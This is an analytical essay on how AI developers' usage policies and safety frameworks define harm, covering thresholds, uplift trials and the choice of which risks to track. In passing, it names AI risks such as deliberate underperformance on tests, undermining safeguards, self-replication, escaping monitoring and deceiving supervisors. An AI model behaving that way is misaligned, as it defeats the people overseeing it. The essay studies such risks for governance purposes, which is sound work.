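# Narrow and broad definitions of harm in AI developers' usage policies and safety frameworks

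## What makes a definition of harm narrow or broad

Companies that develop large AI models publish two kinds of rules about harm. A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists what customers may not do with a model, such as build weapons, run scams or harass people. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests its own models for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do once a model has them. The definition of a weapon in a usage policy affects whose account the company closes, and the definition of a dangerous capability in a safety framework affects whether a new model has to wait for more safeguards.

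A narrow definition of harm covers fewer cases than a broad one. A company's preference between them depends a good deal on who must follow the document.

### Whom each document binds

Developers write usage policies into their terms of service or model licenses, which makes them legally binding on users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including the end users of other firms' products built on its model Claude. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman observes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules.

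A safety framework sets rules for the company that publishes it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of these frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The company's own staff normally judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

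So the company interprets both documents, but a broad reading affects it differently in each case. When it reads a usage policy broadly, the customer loses access, while the company loses some revenue at most and stays free to remove people it would rather not serve. A broad reading of a threshold burdens the company itself with delay, security spending and safeguards that irritate users. One would therefore expect companies to word usage policies loosely and read frameworks narrowly. Klyman's finding that developers also use their policies to keep out competitors and particular industries fits the first expectation. The evidence on frameworks fits the second less well. Anthropic (2026) reports that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

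Legal scholars similarly worry that government agencies might write vague rules if they expect to interpret them later. *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, tested this on American agencies and concluded that the worry was misplaced. The finding is only partly reassuring about AI companies, because agencies write their rules knowing that a court may review them, and AI companies mostly do not.

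A harm can also move between a safety framework and a usage policy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it to other instruments, including its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. This change partly replaced the company's duty to track a capability with a duty on customers to follow usage rules.

### The parts of a definition

A full definition of harm has seven parts: the harm itself, how severe it must be, who causes it, with what intent, how much the model helps, which exceptions apply, and how sure the company must be before it acts. A drafter can tighten or loosen each one separately.

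Several of the features that make a definition narrow or broad appear in a single sentence from Google DeepMind (2025), which added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviors. That alone would be a very broad description of harm, since teachers and advertisers also change beliefs and behaviors. The rest of the sentence narrows the harm but not the actor, who can be anyone. The change must be systematic and substantial, occur in "identified high stakes contexts", and reasonably lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

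Safety frameworks usually set a minimum severity for the harms they cover, but usage policies rarely do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines using figures for casualties and economic damage. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), by contrast, put academic dishonesty in the same list as foreign election interference.

Definitions can also limit which actors count. METR records that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, since replaced, had one threshold for help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and another for help to moderately resourced state weapons programs. The novice threshold is narrower than the large number of novices suggests, because a model that gives a trained specialist one missing step stays below it if the model cannot take a beginner through the whole process. Microsoft addresses this by grading the actor's skill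 and the weapon's novelty together, so that a meaningful boost to a medium-skilled person making a known weapon and a meaningful boost to a PhD-level expert making a novel one both count as "high".

A definition of harm can be limited by what a product is designed to do or by what its maker intends. An older Anthropic clause, quoted in Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, used the first kind of limit, covering weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". A clause in the current policy uses the second, covering products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm". The difference matters in practice because the company sees a request and has to guess the intent behind it. Capability thresholds can largely avoid this problem, since they describe what a model could do for someone with bad intentions.

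Frameworks usually express the degree of help as uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measured uplift therefore depends on the baseline. In the texts METR compares, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A company that compared its model with whatever is online today, including rival models, would find less uplift as the field improved. Meta's threshold, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, could be read as using this baseline. Usage policies tend to set a much lower bar, with verbs such as "facilitate" and "promote" that any help at all might satisfy.

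Exceptions narrow a definition by removing cases it would otherwise cover. Some are fairly precise, such as Anthropic's exception for security testing that the system's owner has authorized. Others depend on the developer's discretion. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions. A prohibition that looks absolute may therefore be narrower in practice than its wording, and the public cannot tell by how much.

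The standard of evidence is easy to miss because it often appears in a different part of the document from the definition of harm. Anthropic can act against users if it suspects that they "may have violated" the policy, without having to establish that they did. For a safety framework, the equivalent question is whether the company must show that a model has a capability or that the model lacks it. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model. A threshold that applies when a capability cannot be ruled out covers many more models than the same threshold would if the capability had to be demonstrated.

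### Breadth and vagueness

A definition's breadth depends on how many cases it covers. This varies independently of its vagueness, which depends on whether two readers would agree on which cases those are.

Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses are broad and fairly precise. They apply to recommendations in eleven areas, from credit to asylum, and name the decisions covered in each, with an exception for grading multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's ban on "illicit activities, goods, or services" is broad and vague, while its ban on real money gambling is narrow and fairly clear. Definitions that are both narrow and vague cause the most trouble in safety frameworks. Anthropic's old threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic training to make and use weapons of mass destruction covered very few situations, but two experts could disagree about whether the same test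 results showed significant help. They could disagree in the same way about Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

A threshold that includes numbers can still be ambiguous. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are quite different. Within six weeks, Anthropic (2026) reworded the threshold to specify the rate at which capabilities advance.

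Criticism of a definition is more useful when it distinguishes vague wording from a high threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the "High" threshold for cyber capabilities vague and the "Critical" one extremely high. Clearer wording would fix only the complaint about "High".

The length of a policy's list of prohibited uses does not measure how broadly it defines harm. In Klyman's count, Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses and the startup Writer's named 14. Only 7 of the 30 policies mentioned weapons explicitly, but a general ban on illegal use would cover most bomb-making even in a policy that did not mention weapons.

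### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about this choice, usually as a contrast between rules (drive no faster than 55 miles per hour) and standards (drive at a reasonable speed). The law professor Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities in his 1983 paper *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if applying it produces the results the rulemaker wanted.

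Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. The aim is for pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A regulator could forbid anyone over sixty to fly. Everybody would understand that rule, but it would ground healthy pilots and might keep some dangerous ones in the air. The regulator could instead forbid anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which fits the aim but means something different to each reader. Or it could publish tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, which might be objective and accurate but would be tedious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit does not solve the problem. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, and one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes tests the wrong thing.

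Diver also suggested measuring the three qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the rule's audience. Agreement among the respondents indicates transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's own answers indicates congruence, and the time they take to answer indicates accessibility. He thought these measures expensive and imperfect, but they show that vagueness can be tested.

Which quality should take priority depends on the rule. Diver expected bright lines where officials handle many disputes, and more flexible or intricate formulas where mistakes about individual cases have very serious consequences. He also noticed that regulators write clearer prohibitions than licensing criteria, because granting a license involves a complicated prediction about the future. By this reasoning, a usage policy should be transparent because it sets prohibitions for a very large public. A capability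 threshold looks more like a licensing criterion, so Diver would predict some opacity. But under a safety framework the company is both licensing board and applicant, roles that are normally separate, and this makes the opacity harder to excuse.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it. Rules take more work to write but less to use, because under a standard each person has to work out what it requires and the adjudicator has to do it again. Precision in advance is therefore worthwhile when the same question will come up often, since the drafter does the work once and saves effort each time the rule is used. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, a distinction he restates in *General Characteristics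 of Rules* (2012), since a rule can be crude and a judge can apply a standard in very fine detail.

Usage policies apply to an enormous number of requests, so Kaplow's argument favors defining their content in advance. Thresholds come up only a few times a year and concern technology nobody has seen yet, which favors waiting to define them. Anthropic's experience supports this to some extent. It specified its early safety levels in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly undefined. Even so, it found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that risk was low, but the tests were too weak to establish that risk was high.

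Leaving a requirement to be defined later also has drawbacks. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, a later reply to Kaplow, points out that a standard lets the regulator learn from what people do before setting a better requirement, but that people who guess wrong must pay to adjust. Standards also give people a reason to act strategically while the requirement is still undecided. An AI company that decides what its threshold meant after training a model has the same reason to act strategically.

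### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare definitions across companies and across both kinds of document.

- Enforceability: can the people and software that apply the definition do so quickly, at the necessary volume, and with consistent results?
- Resistance to gaming: how easily can someone satisfy the words while defeating their purpose? For a usage policy that person is usually a customer. For a framework it is the company.
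- Auditability: could an outsider, with the evidence available, tell whether the company kept the rule?
- Coverage: which harms does the definition miss, and how much legitimate use does it stop along the way?

Making a rule easy to audit often conflicts with other aims, such as careful testing. Anthropic's first framework required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. Nobody could have identified this lapse if the framework had only promised to test "regularly". But Anthropic also concluded that the deadline encouraged rushed testing, so it extended the interval to six months.

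### Two clauses on explosives

A hypothetical narrow clause might forbid using a model to synthesize high-yield explosives in order to injure people, while a broad one might forbid using it to facilitate making or using explosives or other dangerous devices. Real policies contain similar clauses of both kinds. An earlier Anthropic policy, archived by ConductAtlas, had a clause on "high-yield explosives", while OpenAI's policy addresses all weapons in one line.

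| Request | Tight clause | Loose clause |
|---|---|---|
| A mining engineer wants help timing the charges in a rock blast | Permits it: no synthesis, no intent to injure | Forbids it, unless an exception applies |
| A novelist wants a convincing bomb-making scene | Permits it, however detailed, because the purpose is a story | Forbids it if describing counts as facilitating |
| Someone wants to fit a release device to a drone | Does not apply: the request involves no explosive | Applies if the device is "dangerous", which depends on what it drops |

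The loose clause over-blocks by refusing the engineer. Adding an exception would bring back Diver's difficulty with the healthy sixty-year-olds. If the exception covers licensed blasters, the company has to check licenses, and if it covers "legitimate industrial use", anyone can claim it by making up a job title. Anthropic's current wording also leaves the engineer's case unclear, because it covers explosives and systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", and breaking rock is destructive. A sensible reviewer would presumably let the engineer through, but the clause gives no grounds for doing so.

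A tight clause that depends on the user's intent can be gamed, because a bomber can claim to be writing a thriller and the company has no way to check. A better clause would ignore intent and limit the help more strictly, forbidding any text that would work as instructions, whoever asks for it. A novelist could still get a scene that conveys the fear and the smell of the workshop, but without the quantities. A reviewer who knows enough chemistry could apply this clause from the conversation alone.

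A definition of harm can be too narrow to cover drone release devices, which anglers use to drop bait offshore and soldiers use to drop grenades. A clause about explosives does not cover the device. Anthropic's policy now covers retrofitted hardware and the fitting of weapons to drones, which formally closes the gap, but a request may mention only a servo, a bracket and a payload weight. The outcome then depends on how much evidence a company requires before it acts. A company that acts on suspicion can look at the rest of the conversation and stop a user who asked about shrapnel an hour earlier, while one that requires proof will probably stop nobody. A ban on all release devices is a rule that any reviewer can apply and any outsider with the transcript can check, but it also blocks anglers.

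## Which harms a safety framework covers

A company that writes a safety framework first has to choose which harms the framework will cover. OpenAI tests for every harm on its main list before a major release, and holds back a model that crosses a threshold until safeguards are ready. Other teams may still deal with a harm that is not on the list, but test results for it will not delay a release under the framework.

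### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the capabilities on its main list Tracked Categories. Since April 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
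- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who would do what with the AI, ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost using older tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

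In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other safety work. The footnote leaves open what counts as a grave injury, and whether the thousands of casualties must come from one event or can add up over many.

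A harm has to meet all five criteria, so the list can be very short even if each criterion is fairly lenient. If seven in ten harms met each criterion, independently of the others, about one in six would meet all five.

OpenAI also keeps a second list, of Research Categories, for capabilities that fail a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- acting for long periods without human direction
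- deliberately underperforming on tests
- surviving and replicating without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for the capabilities on the second list, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, periodically reviews the results. There is no deadline for moving a capability to the first list.

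### Three harms put through the criteria

A pandemic agent is the easiest harm to classify, but even this takes some interpretation. There is a clear causal path in which a model helps someone obtain, grow and release a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's tests follow that path in five stages and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. The harm would also clearly be severe, since OpenAI thinks a novel agent of the most dangerous class could kill millions.

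The harm is less obviously net new, because state laboratories made biological weapons long before chatbots existed. It qualifies because the criterion depends on who causes the harm and at what cost, and a person with basic training could not have made such weapons with the tools of 2021. A pandemic takes months to spread, so it is not instantaneous and meets the last criterion only if no feasible measure would stop it. That is easier to argue for a novel virus than for one with a vaccine in stock.

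Suppose a small political group uses a model for mass persuasion, holding tailored conversations with ten million voters, and changes the result of an election. This is plausible, and it is net new by the same reasoning as the pandemic agent. Propaganda is old, but a small group could not have held ten million separate conversations in 2021.

Severity is harder to establish. OpenAI measures it in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a stolen election need not cause any of these. It would qualify only if it led to something like a civil war or an economic collapse, and an analyst would have to defend each further step. Severity is also hard to measure. Researchers can test whether a conversation changes what people say they believe, but the criterion requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and it is hard to infer thousands of deaths from a shift of a few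 points on an attitude scale. Whether the harm is irremediable depends on whether one means the change in voters' opinions, which they can reverse, or the resulting government, which they have to live with.

Slow psychological harm could be severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. Suppose a chatbot with 500 million users gradually makes some of them isolated or delusional. If it gravely injures one user in 100,000, the total is 5,000 people, which meets the threshold if psychological injuries count and separate cases can be added together.

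But this harm fails other criteria. It takes months to develop and affects few users, so a test before release would need either a very large trial or a proxy, such as whether the model encourages delusions in scripted conversations. The harm is clearly not instantaneous, and it is probably not irremediable either, because the company can retrain the model once it notices the problem, though this comes too late for the first users.

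Capability thresholds would fit this harm poorly even if OpenAI listed it. They are based on the assumption that more capable models are more dangerous, but a less capable chatbot that flatters people may do more psychological damage than a more capable one that does not. Usage policies do not help much either, because they restrict what users do, and in this case the user is the person harmed.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

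OpenAI gave three reasons for removing persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. First, it said other rules already covered persuasion. It prohibits political manipulation in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and restricts political campaigning with its tools. Second, it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work on technical standards and state legislation for tracing where AI-generated content comes from. Third, it said that the framework concerns a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria they fail, though the reference to severe harm suggests severity.

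The first reason is weak on its own, because OpenAI also forbids customers to make weapons and still tracks biological capabilities. The second is better, but tracing the origin of content does little about persuasion when users already know they are talking to a chatbot.

The third depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its criteria, and OpenAI seems to have applied them more leniently to AI self-improvement. Faster AI research does not kill anyone directly, but OpenAI is concerned that it could outrun the company's ability to notice and control new risks, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. If such an indirect path to harm is acceptable, then a path from a manipulated election to a war might be too. OpenAI could reply that self-improvement makes every other risk harder to manage and may be impossible to reverse. That is a real difference, but it concerns how the two risks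 compare, which the published criteria do not settle.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the threshold "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They cited no new evidence that the danger had grown. Their reason was essentially that the company had done enough research to write a threshold, and they promised more work on measuring the risk.

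Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The company also accepts that manipulation does damage more slowly than other threats and that society can partly defend itself, so it concludes that very costly security for such models would not be worthwhile. Both companies consider how quickly a harm arrives, but OpenAI uses speed to help decide whether to list a harm, while Google DeepMind uses it to decide how much protection a listed harm needs. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm can still be large.

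Including manipulation in its safety framework has had practical effects on Google's work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, compared with 12 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and a section on independent external testing. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but 15 pages is more than a company would need if it included the category only for show. However, the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cybersecurity and CBRN threats but none on manipulation.

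OpenAI has since addressed manipulation in a different document, its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It has tables of risk tiers for the other harms but none for this one. OpenAI explains that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

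A reasonable argument for using monitoring against influence operations is that a single request for a political message looks like ordinary copywriting, and the operation becomes visible only as a pattern across many messages and accounts. But monitoring can start only once the model is in use, so it gives the company no reason to delay a release. It also works only while people use the model through the company's own service, so it doesn't help if someone steals the model.

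### The lists in late 2026

| Framework | Version | Harms on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | As described in July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
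| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | As described in July 2026 | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; AI sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | CBRN threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | 2025 | Malicious use, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks; loss of control |
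| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |

The last three rows come from the generation of frameworks that METR compared in 2025, and those companies may have revised their lists since. "Misaligned" AI means AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, and "loss of control" means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

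Biological and chemical weapons appear in every row. Cyberattacks appear in every row except Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company addresses them elsewhere. In a proposal for regulation, Anthropic (2026) listed offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that the law should require developers to test for. The company also restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber capabilities, giving it to selected partners for defensive security work and later to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

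Anthropic keeps two lists of harms because the documents have different purposes. When it introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and other regulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. The December announcement did not mention harmful manipulation among the harms in the compliance framework, but the company's July 2026 description did.

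Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation, which its voluntary policy does not list, even though a voluntary policy can go beyond the law. The voluntary policy has a category for automated research that the compliance framework does not name. A reader therefore needs both documents to see which harms the company covers.

OpenAI's two documents also differ in how severe a harm must be. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The OpenAI compliance document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, thresholds that follow the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The compliance document's death threshold is much lower, but because it applies only to single incidents, a chatbot that gravely injured 5,000 people one at a time could meet the Preparedness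 Framework's threshold without meeting the compliance document's.

A longer list of harms can also commit a developer to less than it suggests. OpenAI's compliance document names all four kinds of CBRN threat, but the upper two tiers in its table describe only biological and chemical ones. For nuclear and radiological threats, the company promises further research. Like manipulation, these threats are on the list without a level of ability that would require a specific response.

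The Preparedness Framework covers some harms that its short list of categories does not name. It has no category for loss of control, but a model that reaches the "High" cybersecurity threshold must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers such safeguards. Protection against a misaligned model therefore depends largely on whether the model is good at hacking. Hacking is relevant because it is one way to escape monitoring, but a model might also deceive the people who supervise it.

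OpenAI may soon change its list of harms. In August 2026, after signs that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. In late September, OpenAI published parts of its new approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run) and says that a framework to codify them is in progress. The changes announced so far concern monitoring, containment and alignment, and do not add or remove a harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the model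 on September 1.

### The argument over short lists

The main argument for a short list of harms is that attention is limited. Every tracked harm needs a threat model, tests that the company repeats for new models, and safeguards that withstand determined attackers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Flynn and colleagues said that Google DeepMind had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment, even as it added a threshold for manipulation.

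A short list of harms also makes it easier to attach serious consequences to each one. OpenAI commits to halting development of a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A developer would be reluctant to promise this for a harm it barely understands. If it did, it might stop harmless projects, or get used to finding reasons to ignore the threshold, which would also weaken its thresholds for biological weapons.

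Critics can reply that the measurability criterion excludes harms because they are hard to test, however severe they are. Nuclear weapons are the best example. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so it gives them priority in its research. But it moved them off the tracked list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. This is a better reason because such barriers affect how likely the harm is.

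OpenAI does not apply the criterion very strictly to harms it has decided to track. It prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means a chemical threat can be on the list without much testing of its own.

The reply is weaker for persuasion. If OpenAI had excluded persuasion only because it was hard to measure, it would have belonged among the Research Categories, as nuclear weapons did. OpenAI left it off both lists, so it must have thought either that persuasion could not contribute to harm on the required scale or that the framework was the wrong tool for it, and better tests would not resolve either problem.

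Whether a harm can be measured also depends on what a company chooses to study. Google DeepMind researched manipulation, then wrote a threshold for it, and a year later published a long assessment of a model against that threshold. A company that does no such research can truthfully keep saying that it has no good test. A company that would rather avoid a threshold therefore has a reason not to study the harm, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it was avoiding a threshold or honestly thought the research would be unproductive.

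It would be better for a company to choose which harms to list based on how plausible and severe they are, and to decide what it promises to do about each one based on how well it can be measured. For a harm with good tests, the company could set a firm threshold that delays a release. For a harm without them, it could set a provisional threshold, a research budget and a date for review. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold comes close to this but is somewhat imprecise, since outsiders cannot check a phrase like "identified high stakes contexts" unless the company says which contexts it has identified.

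In April 2026, Google DeepMind also extended its framework to lesser harms by adding "Tracked Capability Levels" below its main thresholds, with lighter safeguards. The level for CBRN threats applies to attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". So far, cyberattacks and manipulation have no lower level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new levels as an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

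None of these lists covers a harm that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies concentrate on risk categories they have already defined and make almost no commitment to look for unknown ones. Google DeepMind does commit to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe harm, and to review its framework at least once a year. At the current pace of AI development, however, a new kind of harm could appear and spread well before the next review.

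## How a capability threshold becomes a test

After a company lists a harm, it has to turn the threshold for that harm into something it can test. OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the model scores lower, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. If doubt remains, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by outside experts. The group then judges all the evidence together and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

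OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model. This makes a high score stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

### Novices and known weapons

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, and almost every word of that definition affects how a test is designed.

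OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That describes a biology graduate better than a complete beginner, and a trial's results will depend on which it recruits. "Known" excludes new pathogens, which belong to the "Critical" level. At that level, the model helps an expert develop a new pathogen or does the whole job through connected equipment. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A trial cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021, so the comparison group normally uses today's, which is more helpful, and the trial will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

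"Enables them to create" is the hardest part of the threshold to test, because nobody can ethically let volunteers finish a weapon. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the equivalent threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. This is a lower threshold than enabling them, because a model that takes a novice from a tenth of the way to a third has helped significantly even though the novice still has no weapon. On the other hand, the threshold also covered deployment, which a model might help with much less than it helps with production.

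### What the trials measured

OpenAI published an early trial in January 2024, before either of these wordings was in force. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university biology course, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered questions on the stages of making a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so the result was consistent with either no uplift or a moderate amount.

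In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times the score without AI.

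It is hard to say whether that is "significant help". A plan that earns 63% may lack an essential step, in which case the extra points bring nobody closer to a weapon. The ratio also depends on the comparison group. If the internet group had scored 40%, the same plans would have shown an uplift of only about 1.6, and with a baseline of 25% no model could show an uplift above 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards and Opus 4 under stricter ones, so in practice it put the threshold somewhere between the two results.

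Written plans may also be a poor predictor of laboratory performance. Active Site, a research organization, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual steps, so models may still be of some use to novices. But the result suggests that a large improvement in planning can lead to a much smaller improvement in laboratory work.

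### Acting when the tests cannot rule a threshold out

The trials were largely inconclusive for both companies, and both added safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the biology threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. It added filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

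OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" as a precaution. The framework left that decision to OpenAI's judgment. It commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination, but does not require OpenAI to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever it is unsure.

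A company has good reasons to add filters before it is sure a model needs them. Anthropic found that the quick tests had stopped distinguishing between models, and a proper trial takes months, by which time the company may have a newer model. Adding filters unnecessarily would also give some biology students unhelpful answers, which is far less serious than the many deaths that could result from wrongly leaving them out.

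However, the argument depends on the safeguards being a fairly light burden. A developer can filter a narrow set of biology questions and still sell the model. OpenAI has promised to halt development at "Critical", so acting on uncertain evidence at that level would be far more burdensome.

Applying safeguards when a company is unsure how dangerous a model is also tells the public less than it seems to. The decision does not show whether the model is slightly or hugely dangerous, and a company that has already added filters has less reason to pay for the trial that would settle this. The filters may not work either. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations, that the company had not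 noticed for eleven months.

Because OpenAI compares its models against a 2021 baseline, a rival's release does not affect whether a model counts as "High", but it can reduce the safeguards that model requires. OpenAI allows itself to adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

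### xAI's numerical limits

Elon Musk's company xAI tried to avoid these disputes over wording by using numbers. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gave when asked neutrally.

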